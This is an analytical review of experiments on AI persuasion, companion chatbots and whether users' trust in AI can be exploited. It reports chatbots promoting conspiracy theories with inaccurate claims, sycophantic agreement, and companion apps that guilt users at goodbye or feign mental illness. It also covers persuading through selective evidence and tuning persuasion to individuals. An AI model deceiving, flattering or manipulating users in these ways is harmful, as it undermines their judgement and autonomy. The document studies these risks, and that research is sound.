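Mercier's account is consistent with the weak form of the comparison. He says that people rely on signs of competence and goodwill, and a deceiver can fake both. He also says that people change their minds when they hear good arguments or trust the source. He is sceptical of predictions that AI will make misinformation radically worse, but in most of the failures he cites, the persuaders had little time, no personal relationship with their audience and no chance to answer objections. These failures are weaker evidence about a persuader who can talk to each person for hours and answer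 every question.

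## What experiments on persuasive and companion AI show

Unlike a campaign leaflet, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. To test how well chatbots persuade, researchers ask people for an opinion, have them chat with a language model instructed to change that opinion, and then ask again.

For the sign-stimulus comparison, it matters whether a chatbot persuades people through content, meaning its facts, examples and arguments, or through cues, such as a confident tone, a friendly manner or the label "AI". A cue effect should appear even when the claims stay the same. To separate the two, a researcher has to change one and keep the other constant, which a simple contest between a chatbot and a person doesn't do. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and gave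 practical help, such as naming vegan brands. But it also used longer words, agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries, and any of these could have helped it persuade them.

### Chatbots that supply facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

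The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. Telling it only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving them by 10.6 points. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", a campaigners' method that relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. The result for deep canvassing suggests that rapport is not the main trigger of persuasion.

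Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to make the models more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions to compare.

The experiments also compared other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
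| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, both from GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| An instruction to supply facts instead of the plain instruction | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is reassuring, since many people fear chatbots that tailor their arguments to each listener. But these models had only details such as a person's age, political party and initial opinion, much less than a companion chatbot could learn in a year.

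A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Argyle et al. (2025) found that a single generic message from an AI changed people's attitudes about as much as tailored messages or an interactive exchange did. This result conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation makes AI more persuasive, and it suggests that much of the effect comes from the arguments themselves.

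Researchers have also tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland in 2025, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one in 25 American participants said they would now vote differently, as did about one in 10 in the other two countries. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, who chatted for roughly six minutes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

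These shifts look much larger than the effect of a late campaign contact, which Kalla and Broockman estimate wins over one voter in 800. But people who state a new intention minutes after a chat may not keep it until election day. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not compare AI directly with real campaign advertisements. The paper made that comparison and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

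The election studies also suggest that content matters, because chatbots told not to use facts persuaded far less. However, the chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and provide evidence, and removing the facts did not test the effect of politeness.

### Champion debaters and a slower machine

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, to test whether chatbots persuade people better than skilled humans do. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine, so the label "AI" can't explain the results, although some participants may have guessed.

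In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations before.

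| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment.)

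For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that may be due to chance.

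Without limits, the AI answered in under a second and averaged 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The coached debaters tied the AI mainly because the limits made it less persuasive, since coaching had improved them very little.

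At equal speed and length, the AI argued about as well as a well-prepared expert, so its usual advantage came from how much it could say. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its advantage.

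This is the best evidence so far for a content effect, but it doesn't exclude cues. People who talked to the slowed AI also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, though these ratings fell only about half as much as their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned. The number of claims may also work as a cue. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check them all, and may assume that a case with so many claims is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish this from the possibility that each claim persuades a little by itself.

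People can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 experienced canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. However, the experiment measured compliance rather than belief.

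Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When Save the Children's potential donors received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

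### Whether the claims have to be true

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, listeners are safer when they can tell which ones are false. Participants in the contest with the debaters mostly couldn't tell, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief more directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. The study had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation, because earlier work with this method had found almost no change in people who chatted about something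 else.

| Model | Change in belief after it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Change after it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

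An automated fact-check rated nine in ten of the theories false, so if truth had a consistent advantage, the right-hand changes would have been larger. With standard GPT-4o, the left- and right-hand changes were about equal, and which was larger varied among the newer models. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

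Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. They seem to have been more careful about what they told other people than about what they believed.

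Corrections worked well. Right after the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second chat rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A belief that changes this readily is not much like the goose's egg-rolling. But the correction was immediate and addressed the exact claims that had misled each person. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one only after drawing other conclusions from the false belief.

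Telling the AI to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory at all, often because it had begun to list facts against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would not reveal.

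People who already trusted AI moved further in either direction, while frequent users moved less. Frequent users may have learned to be careful, which would be evidence against a fixed response, but this is only a correlation, and they may have differed in other ways.

### Changing the label or the manner

A cleaner way to test a cue is to keep the writer the same and change only who people think is writing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and tried to talk them out of their view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

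Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, they said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. They therefore spent less effort defending their own view and were more open to the other one, which has little to do with a special trust in machines. This is a cue effect, since the label alone set it off. The evidence is imperfect, though, because one group argued more than the other, and the model's later messages may have differed in response.

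Other research finds a more familiar kind of trust, based on beliefs about the source. Stanford (2025) reports work by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages against their own position if they believed an AI had written them. They thought an AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These beliefs could all be false of a fluent AI that companies have tuned to persuade, and still make people more receptive to it.

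The label doesn't always matter, however. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The topic may explain the difference. Facts can do much more to settle whether a conspiracy theory is true than when it is best to exercise, so cues have more room to influence opinions about exercise.

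Companies often design chatbots to be agreeable, so researchers have also studied flattery. In a University of Michigan study described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. After they chose, an AI either supported their reasoning or challenged it. Support made people more confident in their choice, but a challenge did not make them significantly less confident. People it challenged were more likely to call the AI machine-like and were less interested in using it again for such conversations.

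The people whom the AI easily encouraged rarely changed their minds when it challenged them, which doesn't fit the idea that AI is an irresistible authority. By contrast, other chatbots moved voters by up to 10 points, and usually moved people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory by more. The participants in Michigan's study received a single response about a question that facts can't settle, whereas a persuasive chatbot can make dozens of claims over several minutes. The study also doesn't separate the effect of flattery from that of content, because a reply that supports someone's reasoning differs in content from one that challenges it.

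Agreement from a chatbot can have practical effects even if it only strengthens what users already think. In *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*, Daniel (2026) reports a study that found that chatbots validate people's views more than other people might, and that this makes users less willing to settle a quarrel.

### Weeks with a companion

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) noted in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that much of what scientists know about how people relate to computers comes from single-session experiments. Such experiments can't show the effects of a long acquaintance.

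Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created the versions by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that leads it to joke, disclose things about "itself", claim feelings and show an interest in the user. This method changes the model's words as well as its tone, so content was not strictly constant, but it varies warmth precisely.

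On 100-point scales, people who used a warm version of the AI felt 10.3 points better understood than people who used a cold one, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, users of the warm versions grew sadder at parting. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to their AI.

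Liking and attachment both rose with warmth up to the moderately warm version, then were lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model from 2025 was somewhat less warm than the moderately warm version, and that models have been getting warmer.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. Using a warm version for four weeks made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. This doesn't rule out a short-term benefit like the one reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which measured loneliness just before and after 15 minutes with a chatbot.

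Most of this evidence concerns attachment, not belief. The measure closest to epistemic trust was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and using information it provided. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful. The topic of conversation mattered more, since people who discussed personal and emotional subjects relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics. Warmth did change one belief, making people 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, though most still thought they are not.

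*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes what appears to be the same trial, with Replika, a popular companion app, as the chatbot. If the comparison group had been given no activity, the companion would have looked more addictive than it was.

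Companies can also design for attachment more aggressively than these researchers did. The same summary cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded manipulatively when users tried to say goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. Such messages kept people engaged for longer. They clearly act as a cue, though they affect how long someone stays rather than what she believes.

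### From the experiment to the world

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade well in tests. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he cautions that using this ability to influence real events may be harder.

The first obstacle is getting people to listen. Participants in these experiments were paid, and most real voters won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 does so, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.05 points. An advertisement that moves people by 0.2 points but reaches half the electorate has twice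 the effect.

This objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to influence them would already have an audience. Rival persuaders could still cancel out each other's effects, and they may have to keep renewing effects that shrink from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months.

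Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply, as the conspiracy experiments show. The chatbots offered reasons, many of them invented. Participants could have rejected these reasons but had no practical way to check them during the conversation, so persuasion and manipulation looked much the same to them.

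The effects of longer use remain untested. The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, with a few minutes of conversation a day, while some users have talked to one companion for years. That trial also didn't test whether people who had grown attached to a chatbot were more likely to believe a false statement from it.

Researchers have also done little to optimise chatbots to influence particular individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues' second model chose replies that it predicted would change opinions, but it had learned from thousands of other people. A system that learned over months which tone, time of day or kind of praise worked on one person might do better, or it might reach the same limit as the warmest version of the companion.

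Newer models may also give different results. The contest with the debaters ended in May 2026, and the four-week companion trial used a model far smaller than the leading systems of its time. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently from its competitors, so results from one model don't necessarily apply even to others of the same generation.

None of these experiments made a chatbot more confident or warmer than people are with one another, kept its claims the same, and measured how many false claims users then accepted. Researchers have pushed only the number of claims well past the human range, from about 12 per conversation to 37, and belief kept rising as the number increased.

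## The argument from supernormal stimuli to AI, premise by premise

Writers who compare chatbots with giant eggs usually leave some steps of their argument unstated. With those steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People decide whom to trust partly by a limited set of cues, such as fluency, warmth and attentiveness.
2. These cues were informative because they cost people something to produce.
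3. AI produces them cheaply, and in stronger forms than people can.
4. Trust keeps rising as the cues get stronger.
5. Learning, reflection and institutions don't correct this in time.

AI can therefore override human epistemic defences.

Punya Mishra comes closest to making the whole argument, though he makes it about AI companions. In *Hardwired for Connection*, Mishra (2025) discussed Ayrin, a woman who had grown attached to "Leo", her ChatGPT companion, and once spent 56 hours in a week on the app. He wasn't surprised, because he thinks human brains are poorly equipped for conversations with modern AI. In his March 2025 essay, he added the comparison with birds. He also pointed out that a chatbot, unlike a plaster egg, can adapt to each user, and argued that understanding such a trap doesn't stop people from responding to it.

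In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra applied the idea to Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Some of these characters reportedly share supposed secrets or invented mental health problems to create a sense of closeness. Mishra accepts that people differ in susceptibility, and he leaves open whether awareness will be enough to protect them. He most fears addiction and dependence, which concern attachment more than belief. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* comes closer to the conclusion about belief, claiming that human-like language and expressions of empathy elicit social responses that "bypass critical evaluation".

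The first three premises could all be true of people who use sensible shortcuts and change them when they stop working. Only premises 4 and 5 need something like a fixed response. Premise 4 applies the test of exaggeration to trust, and premise 5 implies that experience and contrary information have little effect on trust or take effect too late. The response must be hard to change, but it needn't be inborn, since peak shift shows that an animal can learn to prefer an exaggerated cue.

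### Cues that used to cost something

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept because it requires only that people rely partly on such cues. However, the studies behind it often measure something broader than belief. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot than before, and attributes some of the increase to the chatbot's warmth. But the participants had also learned how useful the chatbot was, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

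*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes further, claiming that language and responsiveness alone are enough to make people treat a machine as a social partner, even when they know what it is. One case that supports this is ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Kirk and colleagues recount that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She evidently found the conversation private, although this doesn't show that she believed anything the program told her. Heyselaar's failure to find the old politeness towards desktop computers also suggests that people can lose such habits.

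Some people do come to believe that an AI has a mind. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after talking with it. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke argues that seeing a mind in such a machine is bound to be common and may even be irresistible. But at the end of the four-week companion trial, most participants still thought that AI systems are not conscious.

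The best evidence for premise 2 comes from job applications. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job advertised. Before large language models spread, a proposal that fitted better by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as cutting her price by $26 (prices ranged from $30 to $250). Employers had good reason to care about fit, because a well-fitted proposal was a sign of effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

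Economists explain this kind of signal by the effort it takes. If good workers find it easier than bad ones to write a careful proposal, they are more likely to write one, and employers can learn something about a worker from the proposal. Once language models could write the proposals, a good fit with the job no longer predicted whether the worker would finish it. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that fitted better had taken less effort.

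Effort is a less convincing explanation for why warmth would be informative. A smile takes almost no effort, and swindlers like Samuel Thompson were charming long before computers existed. Maynard replies that genuine concern takes attention that a person could have given to something else. That would make years of kindness informative, but not a pleasant telephone manner.

Premise 3 claims that AI can produce the cues in premise 1 with little effort and that it takes them beyond the human range. The first claim is plainly true, but the second depends on the cue. A good newspaper article is already about as easy to read as prose can be, so a chatbot's fluency is within the human range and is remarkable mainly for how little effort it takes to produce. A chatbot's patience does exceed that range, because no friend is available at every hour without ever getting bored. *Harmful Traits of AI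 Companions* (2025) uses the term "unconditional amiability" for a companion that always likes the user and never gets angry, and gives the popular chatbot XiaoIce as an example. An AI can also make more claims in a few minutes than a person can.

### Whether more of a cue brings more trust

Premise 4 has the least support. Kirk and colleagues found that liking and attachment peaked when a companion was moderately warm. They suggest that people may recoil when a machine shows more emotion than they expect from something that isn't human.

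*CompanionSim* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user, people found them less likable and less humanlike, and trusted them less, both emotionally and as a source of sound answers. Companion-like behaviour as a whole lowered all of these ratings among women but made no significant difference among men. The effects were small, and trust ratings don't measure whether people accept a particular claim, but a cue that is supposed to trigger trust should not reduce it.

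One result from the companion trial does seem to fit premise 4. Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose steadily with the warmth of the version they used, with no sign of a peak. But the warmer versions also made more claims about their own feelings and experiences. Participants may have believed some of these claims, which would be an effect of what the AI said.

A peak wouldn't completely refute the argument either. Kirk and colleagues measured warmth relative to the AI model's normal behaviour, so their moderately warm version could still have been warmer than most people. Someone who drops premise 4 could say that trust rises somewhat past the human level and then falls. Companies could look for the peak and design for it. On this weaker version, however, exaggeration gives AI only a limited advantage, and it would take a very large one to override anyone's judgement.

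### Whether correction comes too late

Freelancer.com also provides a test of premise 5. In April 2023, it introduced, without advance notice, a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. Only some workers could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million cover letters from the months before and after the introduction. Workers who used the tool produced letters that were better tailored by 1.31 standard deviations.

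Employers came to rely less on tailored letters, which is not what we would expect if the letters triggered trust the way red feathers trigger a robin's attack. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for the same kind of work. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%.

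This correction was fast, but employers also discounted letters written without the tool, so workers who still took trouble over their letters got less credit. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In it, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. They estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, which makes them a poor replacement for written proposals. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, though they regard that result as preliminary.

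Employers on this website were also in an unusually good position to learn. They received about 50 applications for an average job and had their own money at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash sees only one answer, and she may never find out it was wrong if it does no immediate harm.

Correction is least likely for people who have become isolated with a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), on chatbots and mental illness, argues that an emotional bond may do more than anything else to keep users from judging a chatbot's answers dispassionately. A friend might object to a strange belief, but a chatbot tends to back down too readily when challenged, and a user who dislikes its attitude can start a new conversation. The evidence so far is reports of individual crises and surveys taken at a single time, and people who were already unwell may have turned to chatbots more often.

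It isn't clear that experience makes ordinary users more careful. In *CompanionSim*, frequent users of AI trusted the chatbots considerably more than others. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, frequent users changed their minds less. Neither finding shows how using AI changes people, because people who trust AI are likely to use it more.

Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim about people, but it may be true of particular users and situations. The employers learned quickly because their mistakes cost them money and they could compare many applicants. Where people don't lose anything by their mistakes and have few cases to compare, a cue may mislead them for years even if their response to it is nothing like an instinct.

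### Maynard's Trojan Horse

Maynard's "Cognitive Trojan Horse" hypothesis is an argument of this kind. He accepts Mercier's view that people resist most attempts at mass persuasion, but suggests that AI might be different because a chatbot may show none of the signs that make people doubt a human speaker, such as hesitation, a hidden motive or a lack of knowledge.

In Maynard's version of the Trojan horse, nothing is hidden. A chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and it earns no commission from the person it is talking to. He calls these "honest non-signals", meaning real properties that mean less than they would in a person. He compares epistemic vigilance to an immune system that works as it should but misses a new pathogen because it has no template for the pathogen.

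People may not discount a chatbot's easily produced answers the way they discount advertisements. Hardly anyone believes an advertisement that calls a product the best, and Maynard thinks this is because anyone can see that the words took no effort and that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer looks as though somebody worked on it, and no seller is visible. It also responds to the user's own question, which would take a person some attention.

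He describes four mechanisms by which this might weaken vigilance. The first is the effect of fluency on belief, which he says persists despite explicit warnings, citing a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg. According to the study's title, warnings reduce the effect, so they seem to weaken it without removing it.

Another mechanism is that a chatbot can appear warm and competent with nothing at stake. A doctor can damage her reputation by giving bad advice, and a good one will say when a question is outside her specialty. A chatbot has no such reputation with the patient, and its answers may sound equally confident on subjects where it had little training data.

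People may also let AI do the judging that their own vigilance would otherwise do, as when they ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or whether to trust a website. Maynard cites a study of 666 people in which those who used AI more were less inclined to think critically, but he points out that people with less of that inclination might have been drawn to AI in the first place.

The last mechanism is sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A listener may notice a human flatterer's plan, but a chatbot trained on such ratings can flatter without one, so the listener may have no plan to notice.

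Maynard expects these effects to be weaker under several conditions, including a warning that the AI may be unreliable, a decision the user knows is important, repeated and clear feedback about errors, expert knowledge of the subject, and other sources to compare. A fixed response should persist under most of these conditions. Maynard's hypothesis is therefore an argument from mismatch rather than exaggeration. It needs the first two premises and the point in the third that the cues are easy to produce, but it doesn't require trust to keep rising as a cue gets stronger. In place of premise 5, it needs only the claim that people haven't yet learned how well a chatbot's fluency indicates its reliability. Maynard says that much of human vigilance is learned, and he allows that people might adjust to AI as they did to advertising.

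He also writes that direct tests of the hypothesis "remain to be conducted", and presents his argument as a source of hypotheses rather than a confirmation of one. The finding he calls most striking is that AI changed political opinions in large experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. This supports his argument less than it may seem to, because the chatbots presumably wrote fluently whatever their instructions, yet they persuaded people more when told to supply facts.

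The cover letters are a closer test, and they give Maynard's argument mixed support. Employers had indeed relied on a cue that AI made easy to produce, and they couldn't tell which letters had taken little effort. But within a month or so they discounted all the letters. People can evidently learn that a kind of writing has lost its value even when they can't tell which examples took little effort.

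One might also object that trusting a chatbot is reasonable if it is usually right. Maynard agrees that this often does people good, since a patient with no doctor nearby may get sound advice, but he worries that a habit formed on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. *On trusting chatbots*, by the philosopher Magnus, explains how this could happen to someone careful. People often check a source by asking about something they already know and, if the answers are good, trust it on the rest. This works with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the questioner's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science fairly well and then go badly wrong about a closely related thesis with a similar history.

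His examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer chatbots make fewer mistakes of this kind. That is good for users, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn where the mistakes are.

Maynard suggests that clever users may be more vulnerable than others. They use AI more, may be too sure that they would notice a problem, and may be better at finding reasons for whatever they believe. He calls this a speculation, and the existing evidence is mostly against it. He relies partly on Kahan's experiment with the gun-control figures, but Stagnaro and colleagues failed to reproduce its result. Careful thinkers are better at recognising false headlines, and on Freelancer.com the experienced employers adjusted most.

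### More arguments than anyone can answer

AI could also change people's minds by arguing well, or by making more arguments than anyone can answer. This worry doesn't depend on the comparison with animals, because responding to reasons is almost the opposite of responding to a red patch.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, without necessarily becoming reliably truthful. Its main concern is how this would affect argument itself. Suppose that people can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones. Someone who gives a claim an even chance of being true should raise her estimate to 90% after hearing a convincing argument for it. If AI can produce an equally convincing argument for 80% of false claims, the same argument should raise her estimate to only about 53% (0.9 ÷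 1.7). She would then be wrong to trust arguments as readily as before, but if she adjusts correctly, she learns much less from them, as employers did with cover letters.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, suggests that an AI could persuade people without lying, by drawing attention to some evidence and leaving out other evidence. The post also casts doubt on the idea that truth will win in the end, since people rarely change their minds when many trusted or intelligent people around them believe something else. An AI that also influences which information people see would be in an even stronger position.

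A sceptic can reply that people don't have to accept an argument just because they can't answer it. Many would suspect a trick, especially if the conclusion would cost them money. A reader commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expects AI systems to have about as much influence as technical advisers have on politicians. These advisers often exaggerate the threats in their field, and politicians listen to them without fully trusting them. The reader makes an exception for AI that is superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making.

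The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues partly supports both sides. The AI beat the champion debaters, but mostly because it could write so much faster. Speed is still an advantage, and it is easy to buy, unlike a debater's talent. But a person who suspects that one chatbot has misled her can use the same speed to get the best objections from another, if she thinks to ask and the second chatbot doesn't share the first one's faults.

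That may not be enough if one company or government controls most of the chatbots. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown and the central danger is a few powerful actors dominating what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". He starts from research, since superseded by the contest with the debaters, that found AI about as persuasive as people. But his worry doesn't depend on any single conversation being irresistible. A company that made small changes to what hundreds of millions of people heard could influence a public debate, even if each person resisted most of its arguments.

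### Searching for what works on one person

A system could also learn what influences a particular user by trying different approaches, measuring the responses, and using the successful ones more often. One user might respond to statistics and another to praise, so the method doesn't depend on a cue that works on everyone. This part of Mishra's case goes furthest beyond Tinbergen, whose dummies couldn't adapt to individual birds.

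In practice, it is hard to get enough information about one person. Suppose one approach changes her opinion by 2 points more than another, on a 100-point scale, but her answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. To measure the difference with a standard error of 1 point, the system would need about 200 conversations using each approach. At one conversation a day, that would take more than a year, and she might have changed by then. A company with a million users could measure the average difference in an afternoon, but it would learn only what works on people in general.

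The experiments so far suggest that an AI's knowledge of a user adds little to its appeal. In the companion trial, some participants talked to an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated its memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for an AI without that access. The access made no difference to how much they liked the AI or to their wellbeing, and only a small difference to how much it seemed like a friend. People also found warm versions without access to earlier conversations more personalised, so much of the feeling of being known may come from manner alone.

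These results don't rule out better optimisation, because that AI remembered its users but wasn't trained to influence them. A comment on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post, raises the possibility of simulating a person and testing different scenarios on the simulation. An accurate simulation would avoid the shortage of real conversations, but somebody would still need to check its accuracy against the real person's responses.

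What the system is optimised to increase also matters. A company can easily record how long people stay in a conversation or whether they come back the next day, but it can't see what they believe. A chatbot optimised on those records may become very good at keeping people talking and bringing them back without becoming any better at convincing them. An advertiser or a fraudster can measure persuasion more directly, by whether people pay.

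### Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

Researchers could test premise 4 with 40 answers to factual questions, half of them wrong. They would write each answer at five levels of warmth, from colder than most people to much warmer, without changing its claims. Each reader would see one version of each answer and rate how likely it is to be true. The researchers would also use ordinary human conversations to find where the human range of warmth ends, which the companion trial didn't do.

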